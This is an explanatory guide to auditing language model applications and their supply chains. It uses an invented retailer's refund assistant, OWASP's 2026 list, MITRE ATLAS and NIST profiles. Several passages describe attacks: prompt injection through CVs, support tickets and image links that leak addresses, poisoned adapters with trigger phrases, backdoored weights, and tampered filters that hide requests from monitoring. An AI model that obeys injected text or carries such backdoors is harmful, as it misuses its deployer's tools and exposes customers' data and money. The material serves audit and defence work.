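# Checklists for auditing language model applications and AI supply chains

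## What an audit of a language model application examines

A language model application is software that uses a language model to turn input into text, decisions or actions. It includes the prompts, data and tools around the model. Support chatbots, contract summarisers and coding assistants are examples. Most organisations assemble these applications using a model from a company or public download site, program packages from open-source developers and servers from a cloud provider. Everything the application takes from others makes up its AI supply chain.

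In an audit, a reviewer says whether an organisation may buy or keep running a language model application, and gives reasons that another person could check. Groups such as OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publish lists of what can go wrong, but a list alone doesn't establish anything about a particular system. The reviewer first needs to know what the system consists of, who controls each part, and what would count as evidence about it.

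### The parts and who controls them

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a free online guide maintained by more than 170 experts, warns that security reviews become difficult when people treat "the AI" as a single component, although it has at least seven.

The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes an existing model's behaviour, so developers don't have to train a new one. The Coalition for Secure AI, a project under the standards body OASIS, asks developers in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) to document where such add-ons came from, as they would for the underlying model. The system prompt is text the developer places before every conversation, giving the rules the model should follow.

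The retrieval index holds documents that the application looks up while it answers. Software cuts each document into chunks, converts every chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists. When a user asks a question, the software finds the closest chunks and adds them to the prompt, where the user doesn't see them. According to OWASP AI Exchange, these indexes rarely enforce the access rights of the original documents, so users may get text they have no permission to open.

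Tools are functions that the model can call, such as searching a database or sending an email. Packages are the software libraries that the application relies on, including the filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. The filters also need to be checked because, as the Coalition for Secure AI points out, an attacker who controls one could let selected requests through while the monitoring shows nothing unusual. Hosting covers the machines that run the model and the login systems that control access to them.

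Who controls these parts depends on how the organisation obtained the application. It may call a hosted model over an API, sending text to a supplier's servers and getting text back. It may download open weights, which anyone can copy, and run them itself. Or it may buy a finished product that includes a model.

| Part | Hosted model over an API | Open weights run by the deployer | Finished product with a model inside |
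|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Supplier | Publisher trains them; deployer chooses, stores and runs a copy | Seller, or the seller's own supplier |
| Adapter | Shared: deployer brings the training data, supplier runs the training | Deployer, even for an adapter from a third party | Seller |
| System prompt | Deployer | Deployer | Seller, perhaps with settings for the buyer |
| Retrieval index | Deployer | Deployer | Seller runs it; buyer supplies documents |
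| Tools | Deployer | Deployer | Seller builds them; buyer grants accounts and permissions |
| Packages | Deployer for its own code, supplier for the model servers | Deployer | Seller |
| Hosting | Supplier for the model, deployer for the rest | Deployer, or a cloud provider it rents from | Usually the seller |

The first two columns follow the division of duties in OWASP AI Exchange. The third shows the typical case, which a contract can change. A deployer who switches from the arrangement in the second column to the one in the first hands over the work of securing the model and can no longer see how it is done. A finished product takes this further, since the buyer may not even learn which model it contains.

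Many organisations seem to have poor visibility of their AI supply chains. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by the firm Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports that 78% of its workshop participants had limited or partial sight of their organisation's supply chain. The figure is only an illustration, because just 18 people from 13 organisations filled in the survey (78% would be 14 of them), and people who attend a workshop on the subject may well know more about it than most.

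### An invented example

A retailer runs a support assistant on its website. The retailer, the assistant and every figure about them are invented.

- The main model is an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters (8 billion weights), which the retailer downloaded from a public hub.
- A third party made the adapter that tunes the model for customer service. It comes as a pickle file, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it.
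- An open-source gateway package receives each request and passes it to a model.
- The retrieval index contains customers' orders and the shop's help pages.
- A tool issues refunds of up to $200 without anyone's approval.
- A hosted model from an outside supplier serves as the fallback when the main model is unavailable.
- The assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day.

The assistant fits two columns of the table. The retailer runs everything itself for most conversations, but when the main model fails, the gateway sends the conversation, including order details, to a supplier that must receive it in readable form for its model to process it. Evidence about the 8-billion-parameter model also doesn't show how the fallback will handle the refund tool. Because of mixtures like this, OWASP AI Exchange recommends recording responsibility for each component rather than giving the whole product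 a single label. It suggests first drawing how data, instructions and actions flow through the system, then listing the parts at each step with an owner or supplier beside each one. A part with no identified owner or supplier is already a useful finding.

### Criterion, evidence and finding

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit criterion as a requirement against which the auditor compares evidence. Audit evidence is verifiable information relevant to the criterion. A finding is the result of the comparison and shows whether the system meets the requirement. The reviewer reaches the audit conclusion, here the decision to buy, keep or refuse, after weighing all the findings together. ISO wrote the guidelines for management systems, but auditors with the right competence can apply them to other kinds of audit. The guidelines also distinguish audits by who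 conducts them. The invented retailer carries out a first-party audit when it examines its own assistant and a second-party audit when it examines the supplier of the fallback.

Criteria may come from a law, a contract, a standard or the organisation's own policy. Choosing them is still difficult for language model applications. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a large catalogue of security controls and is adapting it to AI, with separate versions for language model assistants and for agents. As of October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project that had "Securing AI Systems" in its title until that month, offered a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. The versions that would fit a support assistant were still only planned, so a reviewer has to find criteria elsewhere.

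A "fail" alone gives the owner little information about what to fix. GAO's *Requirements*, the US Government Accountability Office's rules on evidence for government auditors, break a finding into criterion, condition, cause and effect. Suppose the criterion for the invented assistant is that the refund tool itself refuses any refund above $200 unless an employee has approved it. The reviewer finds that the limit appears only in the system prompt and that the tool will pay any amount the model submits (the condition). The developer had relied on the model to follow the prompt (the cause). A customer who gets the model to submit a larger refund can therefore collect more than $200 (the effect). Because the finding records the cause, the owner can see that the limit needs to be in the tool's code.

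### Four kinds of evidence

The same criterion shows how much the kinds of evidence differ in strength.

A supplier statement is a seller's own answer or document that the reviewer has not checked. If the firm that built the refund tool writes "refunds are capped at $200", this proves that the firm made the claim, which may help in a contract dispute, but not that the cap exists. An accurate statement can still mislead. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of vendors who promise a "private instance", a phrase that may describe only the API while the model runs on the vendor's own cluster.

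The next kind of evidence is a document that the reviewer has obtained and traced to its origin, such as a dated change record in which the developers introduced the cap. It existed before the audit, and nobody wrote it to please an auditor. It proves that somebody decided on a cap on a certain day, but not that the running tool has one.

Inspecting the system closes that gap. The reviewer reads the code now in use, finds the line that compares the amount with 200, and checks for any other route to the payment system that bypasses it. This shows how the system worked on the day of the inspection.

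A test shows how the system responds to a specific input in a specific configuration. For example, the reviewer uses a test account to request a $201 refund and sees the tool refuse. This test alone would not have revealed the second route to the payment system, so an important criterion should get both an inspection and a test.

The order follows ordinary audit practice. GAO consider evidence from an auditor's own examination, observation or computation generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and prefer evidence from a knowledgeable, unbiased third party to evidence from the management under audit. They add that these comparisons are not enough on their own to judge evidence, and that a large volume of evidence does not make up for irrelevance. For example, forty pages of supplier policy about data centres provide no evidence about the refund cap. NIST divide assessment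 methods into examining, interviewing and testing, and give each a level of depth and coverage, so an auditor who is told "we tested it" should always ask how much.

The supply arrangement limits how far up this order a reviewer can get. The retailer can inspect its own refund tool but not the hosted fallback, so for the fallback it has to rely on statements, documents and whatever it can learn by testing from outside. It is still accountable for that part. For controls that a customer cannot apply itself, OWASP AI Exchange advises requiring them of the supplier and then verifying the evidence the supplier provides.

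### Where ordinary software review falls short

Much of an ordinary software review still applies. Auditors still have to check passwords, access rights, logs and package versions. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (the project's page of use cases, under its old name) treats the existing controls as a common foundation, with methods similar to those for any software. The refund cap, for example, is plain code that does the same thing every time, so an inspection and a couple of tests can mostly establish whether it works. It is much harder to find out whether the model will request a $150 refund that nobody is owed.

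Model weights are hard to audit because nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code. A reviewer can find the line of code that enforces a cap, but there is no equivalent line among 8 billion numbers, because what the model has learned is spread across them. This also makes tampering hard to see. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, changes to a few weights might have little noticeable effect, but past some threshold they can alter the model's behaviour dramatically. A reviewer can establish that a file is the one its publisher released, but this doesn't show what the publisher trained into it, which could include a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

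Outputs also vary between runs. A language model calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, and applications commonly pick among the likely ones with some randomness. The same complaint can therefore get a refund one day and a polite refusal the next. Suppose the invented assistant pays an undeserved refund in one conversation out of 1,000. A reviewer who runs 100 test conversations has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, since 0.999 to the power of 100 is about 0.90. At 10,000 conversations a day, the retailer would pay about ten undeserved refunds, worth up to $2,000. OWASP AI Exchange says that evaluation characterises behaviour and does not prove correctness. It recommends recording the model version, configuration, test data and operating context with each result, because a new prompt or document source can invalidate earlier evidence.

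The most important difference for the refund tool is that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. This allows prompt injection, in which text the model reads makes it act against the developer's intent. For example, a job applicant can hide a line in his CV that tells the screening software to approve him, and the model may comply. Databases have a related problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models may never have such a fix, because a model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts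 the next token from the text it receives.

David C says that filters, training and clear marking of outside text make the attack harder, but he distrusts any product that claims to stop it. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone can trick into using privileges they lack on their behalf. A reviewer who accepts this will spend less time on whether the model can be fooled and more on what happens once it has been. If the model can call tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them.

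He also passes on a design rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes a party's text, it should have no more privileges than that party. The invented assistant breaks this rule because it can grant a customer $200 while processing that customer's text, and customers have no right to grant themselves money.

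## The published risk lists and what they cover

A reviewer who finds that the refund tool breaks this rule still has to look for other problems, and a published risk list is a convenient place to start. Publishers write these lists to raise awareness, so an application can't pass or fail one. OWASP publishes testable requirements in a separate document, the AI Security Verification Standard. Among the main risk lists, OWASP's describe weaknesses and attacks, MITRE ATLAS describes the steps attackers take, and NIST's describes harms, many of which can occur without an attacker.

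### The ten entries of the OWASP list

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications covers the kind of software described above. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition 3 August 2026 and credits it to hundreds of AI security experts. The blogger Eric (2026) summarizes each entry in one line in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*. The table uses those summaries, definitions from Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, and ranks from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by Invicti, which sells application security tools.

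| 2026 rank | Entry | What can go wrong | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Something the model reads changes its behaviour in a way the developer did not intend. | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals personal data, trade secrets or passwords to someone with no right to them. | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model does damage because it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. | 6 |
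| 4 | Supply chain | A model, adapter, dataset or package from outside has a flaw, or someone has tampered with it. | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone plants material in the data for training, fine-tuning or retrieval, perhaps to create a backdoor. | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Heavy use makes the service fail, runs up the bill or lets an attacker copy the model through its answers. | 10 |
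| 7 | Misinformation | The model gives a wrong but believable answer, and a person or program acts on it. | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | A user extracts or reconstructs the system prompt or other text meant only for the model. | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The retrieval index returns text the user may not see, or text an attacker has planted. | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output unchecked and may run it as code. | 5 |

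The risk numbers can change between editions. "LLM03" meant supply chain in 2025 and means excessive agency in 2026, so if a supplier claims to have dealt with LLM03 without giving a year, the buyer can't tell which risk the supplier means. Readers can also mistake an old edition for the newest. When Eric checked on 5 August 2026, OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although the 2026 edition was already available elsewhere on the site.

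Several entries cover more than their names suggest. Prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images or audio, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). It also includes text that arrives through a trusted channel. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026) gives one of OWASP's examples, in which an outsider writes an instruction into a support ticket. An employee's language model reads the ticket and carries out the instruction with the employee's access rights, for instance by copying out a database that the outsider could not have opened. The invented retailer would have the same problem if its staff used a second model to summarise complaints.

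Hidden context exposure had the narrower name "system prompt leakage" in 2025. The new entry also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else the developer shows to the model but not to the user. In an article produced with OWASP, SC Media relays the advice that developers should assume users can discover this text, keep passwords out of it, and never rely on it alone to enforce permissions. A $200 limit that exists only in the invented assistant's system prompt would go against the advice on permissions.

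Improper output handling fell furthest in the ranking but grew in scope. It now covers chat windows that automatically load images from links in the model's answer. An attacker who can influence the answer gets the model to write an image link that points to the attacker's server and contains a customer's home address. The customer's browser then requests the image, which sends the address to the attacker without anyone clicking anything. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the entry dropped because the ones above it had become more urgent, not because output handling had become safe.

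Unbounded consumption rose partly because one message can now trigger many operations. Eilon Cohen of the security firm Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that a single request can turn into dozens or hundreds. If the invented assistant allows each customer 20 messages an hour and one message can trigger 100 model calls, a customer can cause 2,000 calls an hour without exceeding the limit. The reviewer should therefore look for a cap on cost as well as on messages.

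OWASP also draws the ten risks as three rings, which Eric and dcod.ch's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) both describe. The outer ring contains the entry points (prompt injection, supply chain, and data and model poisoning). The middle ring contains weaknesses that make a successful attack worse (excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling). The centre contains the impacts (sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation).

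One incident can involve all three rings. Suppose a customer of the invented retailer types an instruction that makes the assistant search every order, the retrieval index doesn't check whose orders they are, and the assistant shows another customer's address. The instruction is prompt injection, the missing check is a vector and embedding weakness, and showing the address is sensitive information disclosure. Other incidents fit the diagram less well, such as an undeserved refund, which is a direct loss of money and has no obvious place among the three impacts.

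Eric's reading of the recommended defences helps in planning an audit. For six entries (1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10), the main defences lie along the path of a single request, so a reviewer can examine much of them by following one conversation through the application. For supply chain and poisoning, the reviewer needs to look at what entered the system earlier, often before it had any users. For unbounded consumption, the reviewer needs to look at the budget, and for misinformation, at the people who act on the answers.

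### How OWASP ranked the entries

For earlier editions, OWASP relied on the judgement of practitioners. For 2026 the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and that 6,639 had enough detail to be sorted. The other 14% were left out. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. According to Help Net Security, the project leads didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn the practitioners' judgement.

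Sensitive information disclosure ranked similarly in the vote and the incident data, and both supported moving excessive agency up the list. In a press release from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says the two sources agree most clearly on excessive agency, and takes this as a reason to start there. The sources differed sharply on prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, which was enough to lift it from ninth place to seventh.

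The weights alone don't explain why prompt injection is still first. If OWASP had averaged the two ranks using those weights, prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh in the incidents, would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, if it came second in both, would score 2.0 and take first place. So either the calculation used something other than plain ranks, such as vote totals in which prompt injection had a very large lead, or the project leads made an allowance for the low incident count. Invicti's account suggests an allowance, since it gives OWASP's explanation of the low count as the main reason the entry kept first place. If that is right, the top position depends partly on whether the explanation is true.

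### Does good defence explain the low count?

OWASP calls its explanation a "defense effect". Teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database, and the count understates the risk. This is plausible, and it would be a mistake to treat a well-guarded risk as a small one. But the number of recorded incidents depends on much more than defence:

recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone notices × share that someone publishes × share filed under prompt injection

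Good defence lowers the second factor, the share of attempts that succeed, but we can't tell from the final count whether it did. In an invented example, attackers make 100,000 attempts and 2% succeed. If victims notice 10% of the successes and publish 10% of those, and half of the published cases are filed under prompt injection, the database gains 10 prompt injection incidents. If 20% of attempts succeed but victims notice only 1% of the successes, with the other rates unchanged, the database still gains 10, even though ten times as many attacks worked.

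The way public databases collect entries could also lower the count. CVE, the best-known public catalogue of vulnerabilities, assigns numbers to flaws in particular products. jericho.blog's *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (2015), which criticizes statistics about SQL injection, points out that CVE does not promise to cover every public disclosure. Prompt injection is harder still to catalogue because it often isn't a flaw in one version of one product. In an interview reposted by malware.news about the OWASP list, Wilson said that CVE descriptions were poorly suited to recording the risks of language models. If a customer tricked the invented assistant into paying refunds, the retailer would probably change its own prompt and tool and tell nobody, because no other company would need a patch.

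The way incidents are classified is another possible cause. OWASP's rings show that an attack can begin as prompt injection, get worse through excessive agency and end as disclosure of private data. If a classifier has to choose one category and the record mostly describes the damage, the case may go under disclosure. OWASP could test this by sorting a sample of the 6,639 incidents twice, once by how they began and once by how they ended. Prompt injection might rank much higher in the first sort.

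Reporting could also explain the high count for misinformation. A customer who gets a wrong answer can see it, take a screenshot and complain, and a journalist can write about it. Someone whose assistant followed a hidden instruction may never find out. Differences in what people notice could therefore explain both disagreements, whereas the defence effect explains only the one about injection. Misinformation may still be more dangerous than voters thought, as Invicti argue, because programs now act on answers that only people used to read. Patel argues in ReversingLabs that the vote and the incidents measure different things, with the vote reflecting what practitioners worry about and the incidents reflecting what has caused harm.

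Another problem is that this explanation applies the defence effect to only one entry. Organisations also work hard to protect private data, yet incidents of sensitive information disclosure are roughly in line with the vote. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which makes filters that stop the injection itself a less convincing cause of the low count. Defences could still keep the count low by limiting what a model can do after a successful injection.

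Defence probably accounts for some of the gap, but OWASP's data don't show how much. Invicti go too far in concluding that low incident counts mean the defences are working. To show that, someone would need to know how many attacks were attempted, or run the same attacks against applications with and without the defences. A reviewer of the invented assistant therefore can't treat the shortage of public incidents as evidence that its defences work. An entry's rank is equally weak evidence about a single application. Improper output handling may be tenth on the list and still be the worst problem in a chat window that loads every link.

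### What the other lists add

OWASP limits the LLM list to models that serve as a component inside an application. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers models that can call tools, keep memory between sessions and set off consequences elsewhere. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the first edition of the agentic list to 9 December 2025, although the list has 2026 in its title. The entries are risks that arise as a system acts over several steps, including attackers redirecting an agent's goal, misuse of tools, abuse of privileges and poisoned memory. They also include insecure messages between agents and errors that spread from one agent to the next. Both lists apply to the invented assistant because it answers questions from help pages and also pays out money.

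OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10 is an older draft, version 0.3, from 2023. It covers attacks on trained models in general, including fraud detectors and image classifiers. It adds attacks on the privacy of training data. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and in model inversion, the attacker reconstructs some of the data from the model's answers. These attacks would matter to the invented retailer if the adapter's maker had trained it on real customer conversations. The draft doesn't cover system prompts or refund tools, since models such as fraud detectors usually have neither.

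MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS lists techniques, or specific methods of attack, and groups them by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining access or getting data out. Suppose someone publishes a poisoned adapter, the invented retailer installs it, and the attacker then types a trigger phrase to obtain a refund. OWASP would describe the first step as a supply chain or poisoning risk. With ATLAS, a reviewer can break the attack into steps and look for evidence at each one: where the adapter came from, who approved it, and whether anyone would notice the trigger or the refund. MITRE updates the catalogue during the year, so reviewers should record the version they used. ATLAS is less useful for failures without an attacker, such as an assistant that misreads the returns policy.

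NIST AI 600-1, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, is broader. NIST published it in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. It suggests actions for twelve areas of risk and covers harm to customers and the public as well as to the organisation that runs the system. It therefore includes unfair treatment and environmental damage, but the areas are too wide to point a reviewer to a particular file or setting.

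The Coalition for Secure AI's supply chain paper is narrower and focuses more on components. It sets out risks and controls for the AI supply chain, so it mostly leaves out text the deployer writes, such as the system prompt.

The next table shows which parts of an application each list covers. "Named" means that the list has an entry, technique or control aimed at that part, and "partly" means that a more general one covers it. The gradings are judgements about each list's scope, and a reviewer who reads the full entries closely could reasonably change some of them.

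| Part | OWASP LLM (2026) | OWASP agentic (Dec 2025) | OWASP machine learning (2023 draft) | MITRE ATLAS (updated through the year) | NIST AI 600-1 (2024) | Coalition for Secure AI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Named | Partly | Named | Named | Partly | Named |
| Adapter | Named | **Gap** | Partly | Partly | Partly | Named |
| System prompt | Named | Partly | **Gap** | Named | **Gap** | **Gap** |
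| Retrieval index | Named | Named | **Gap** | Named | **Gap** | Partly |
| Tools | Named | Named | **Gap** | Named | **Gap** | Partly |
| Packages | Named | Named | Named | Named | Partly | Named |
| Hosting | Partly | Partly | **Gap** | Partly | Partly | Named |

The OWASP LLM list covers every part of the invented assistant, so it is a sensible first choice. It is weakest on hosting, where its entry on consumption covers load and cost but not who can log in to the machines, so ordinary security criteria have to cover access. The adapter also deserves attention, because a reviewer who used only the agentic list could examine the refund tool thoroughly without ever opening this third-party file, which changes how the model uses the tool.

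A full row doesn't mean that a list covers every risk to that part. The table also treats each part separately, but some problems arise from a combination of parts. For example, a reviewer of the invented assistant could check both the main model and the fallback without asking whether customers' order details may go to the fallback's supplier.

### Finding what a list leaves out

OWASP's 2026 document has an appendix that matches its ten entries to nine other frameworks, which Invicti lists. They include ATLAS, NIST AI 600-1 and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. This map saves work for an organisation that already uses one of those frameworks. It can't show which risks the OWASP list lacks, because it only has rows for the ten entries. A map with every row filled in could look complete and still leave out half of the other framework.

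To check a list for completeness, the reviewer works in the opposite direction, taking each item on an outside list and looking for it in the list under examination. Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms, ran this kind of check against the twelve areas of NIST AI 600-1 and found seven covered, four partly covered and one missing. Eticas could find the missing area because it started from NIST's areas.

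Anyone can grade the OWASP LLM list in the same way. The grades below are based on how Infosecurity Magazine, SC Media and Invicti describe the scope of its entries. "Partly" means OWASP covers some of the area or mentions it only as a possible result of another risk.

| NIST AI 600-1 area | What it concerns | In the OWASP LLM list (2026)? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons information | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Missing |
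| Confabulation | Confident but false answers | Covered by 7 |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, advice on self-harm | Partly, as a result of 1 |
| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data | Covered by 2 |
| Environmental impacts | Energy and other resources used by models | Missing |
| Harmful bias and homogenisation | Unfair treatment of groups; outputs that become too alike | Partly, as a result of 1 or 4 |
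| Human-AI configuration | People who trust or use the system wrongly | Partly, in 7 |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content that spreads | Partly, in 7 |
| Information security | Attacks on the system, or attacks made with its help | Covered by several entries |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets | Partly, in 2 and 6 |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Including sexual images of real people | Partly, as a result of 1 |
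| Value chain and component integration | Parts from others that nobody has checked properly | Covered by 4 |

On this grading, OWASP covers four areas, partly covers six and misses two. The omissions fit its purpose, since a list about application security has little reason to include energy use. The partly covered areas are more likely to mislead a reviewer. Suppose the invented assistant refuses valid refunds more often when customers write in imperfect English. Nobody has attacked it or tampered with a file, and it hasn't leaked anything. If a reviewer turned the ten entries into a checklist, the assistant might pass every item even though the retailer may be treating some customers unfairly.

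The number of covered areas is a poor summary, because one area may matter far more than another to a particular buyer and a lenient grader can mark a partly covered area as covered. Comparing OWASP with NIST also won't find a risk that NIST left out. It helps to use a second list with a different unit, and to ask how each item on the organisation's own list of parts could fail.

In its *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), Cisco compared several lists and concluded that MITRE ATLAS, NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning and the OWASP lists each cover only part of the field. This agrees with the gaps in the tables above, but Cisco isn't a neutral judge. It sells AI security products, and the report presents Cisco's own framework as the one that brings the pieces together. A company that chooses the headings for a comparison can easily choose ones that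 suit its own framework. Cisco's individual claims are still worth checking. If it marks a risk as absent from ATLAS, the reviewer can search ATLAS for that risk and, if it is absent, decide whether the application needs a checklist item for it.

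## Turning a risk list into checklist items

A checklist item, unlike an entry on a risk list, is a statement about one application that a reviewer can find true or false from named evidence. A reviewer can get from an entry to its items in seven steps:

1. Fix the scope of the review and write down the edition of the risk list.
2. Drop the entries that cannot apply, and record why.
3. Split each remaining entry into the causes that could produce it.
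4. Write one true-or-false item for each cause.
5. Give each item its evidence, a test, a pass condition and a person who answers for it.
6. Mark the items whose failure blocks approval.
7. Set the decision rule before anyone starts testing.

The supply chain entry in OWASP's 2026 list, worked through for the invented assistant, shows what each step involves.

### From one entry to its causes

The scope states which system the reviewer is examining, its version, the date of the review, and which parts are included. For supply chain reviews, NCSC New Zealand's guidance *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* lists six components: training data, model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. At the invented retailer, "model" includes the main model and the adapter, "software" includes the gateway, and "third-party services" includes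 the fallback. The retailer's ordinary IT audit already covers its servers, so the reviewer leaves out infrastructure and hardware. The reviewer records this exclusion because someone reading the result next year may otherwise assume that this review covered the servers too.

The scope includes the edition because the numbers change between editions, so the reviewer writes "LLM04:2026" rather than "LLM04". For one of its AI security requirements, HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, lists other documents that discuss the same subject and gives the edition and exact place in each, such as control 41 in the Databricks framework of September 2024. A later reader can then find the text that the requirement's author had in mind.

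Reviewers can drop an entry from the risk list only if the application lacks the component that the entry covers. For example, they can drop the entry on vector and embedding weaknesses for a contract summariser with no retrieval index. They should not drop an entry because the risk seems unlikely, since the review has not yet established how likely any of the risks are.

All ten entries apply to the invented assistant, but some of the causes within them don't. For example, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* includes the extra risk from models that run on users' own devices. The retailer runs its model only on its own servers, so the reviewer writes, "On-device models: not applicable, because the model runs only on our servers. Reopen if the phone app gets its own model." Anyone can check that reason and see from the note what change would make it false.

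The next step is to split the entry. The 2023 edition, which a Japanese translation preserves as OWASP's *LLM05*, listed five common causes of supply chain trouble:

- outdated or abandoned packages
- a vulnerable pre-trained model as the starting point for further training
- poisoned training data from the public
- models that nobody maintains any more
- unclear terms and privacy policies at the company that operates the model

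The 2025 edition adds adapters shared on public hubs. The causes listed in this entry need different evidence from different people. A developer can update a package in an afternoon, but someone from the legal department has to review the terms of a hosted model. If the checklist had only one item for the whole entry ("the supply chain is secure"), a failure wouldn't show who has work to do.

Entries also overlap. The 2025 page on supply chain notes that the entry on poisoning discusses some of the same risks. If a reviewer splits each entry into checklist items separately, a poisoned dataset behind the adapter will appear under both, and the retailer will have to address it twice. It is simpler to list the cause under one entry and cross-reference it under the other.

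### Writing the items

A common mistake is to turn the name of the risk into a question or a promise. The table compares such an item with a usable one. The example is invented, including version 1.2 of the adapter.

| | Bad item | Usable item |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The model is secure against poisoning. | The adapter's maker has named the source of every dataset behind adapter version 1.2. |
| Part it concerns | The main model, the fallback or the adapter | Adapter version 1.2 |
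| Evidence | Anything from a brochure to a research paper | The maker's list of datasets, and the pages where their publishers describe them |
| When it fails | Nobody can tell | The reviewer can't trace at least one dataset to a source |
| What a pass shows | Somebody answered yes | The maker can account for its data |

The usable item covers much less than the bad one. A poisoned adapter could still pass it, because a dataset with a known source can contain planted material. But a reviewer can find the usable item false, and the maker then knows what to supply. A supplier could answer yes to the bad item for years, and nobody could show that the answer was wrong.

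The supply chain entry becomes eight checklist items for the invented assistant, one for each cause. The retailer itself chose the limits in the pass conditions.

| No. | Item | Evidence | Test | Pass condition | Who answers | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The inventory lists every model, adapter, package and outside service the assistant uses. | AI bill of materials; list of what is running | Compare the two | Nothing is running that the inventory lacks | Platform lead | No |
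| 2 | The main model's files are the ones its publisher released. | Files on the live server; publisher's signature or hashes | Verify the signature or recompute the hashes | Every file matches | Platform engineer | Yes |
| 3 | No model file can run code when the server loads it. | File formats; loading code | Offer the loader a harmless pickle file on a test server | No live file is a pickle, and the loader refuses the test file | Machine learning engineer | Yes |
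| 4 | The retailer knows who made the adapter. | Maker's hub account, website and earlier work | Look for the maker outside the hub | A named person or firm confirms publishing it | Product owner | No |
| 5 | The adapter's maker has named the source of every dataset behind version 1.2. | Maker's dataset list | Trace each dataset to its publisher | No dataset without a source | Product owner | No |
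| 6 | The gateway package has no known serious vulnerability. | Installed version; public vulnerability databases | Scan on the day of the review | No open vulnerability rated high or critical | Security engineer | Yes |
| 7 | The main model's publisher still maintains it. | Publisher's release notes | Look for a notice of retirement | No such notice, and a reply to a query within 30 days | Product owner | No |
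| 8 | The fallback's supplier may not train on customers' order details. | Signed contract; account settings | Read the clause and look at the setting | The clause forbids it and the setting is off | Legal counsel | Yes |

The inventory comes first because the other items protect only the parts that someone has thought to check. SC Media reports OWASP's advice to keep such an inventory current, sign it, and include adapters and training files as well as packages. If item 1 fails, the reviewer adds the missing part and writes checklist items for it, so the failure needn't block approval.

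For item 2, OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source security, explains that a signature lets the retailer verify that a model came from the expected publisher and that nobody has tampered with it since. Item 4 follows the University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, whose checks include looking for the maker outside the model hub and treating an unverified account with no clear history as a warning sign.

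The invented assistant fails item 3 before any testing, because its adapter comes as a pickle file. Oxford's advice would allow such a file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where code can do little damage. That exception doesn't suit the live assistant, because the server that loads the adapter also receives customers' order details and so can't be cut off from sensitive data. The retailer could ask the maker for the same adapter in a format that stores only numbers, or run the main model without the adapter.

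The last two columns need as much thought as the rest. The person who answers should be able to produce the evidence, which often rules out the project manager. Someone else should also check that evidence. If the engineer who installed the adapter is also the reviewer for item 3, the retailer is relying almost entirely on that engineer's word.

### Mandatory items and the decision rule

Suppose the other nine entries bring the checklist to 50 items, and the retailer approves any application that scores at least 90%. The assistant passes 47 items, or 94%, but one of the three it fails is item 3. The retailer would therefore approve an assistant whose adapter can run a stranger's code on the server that handles customer orders.

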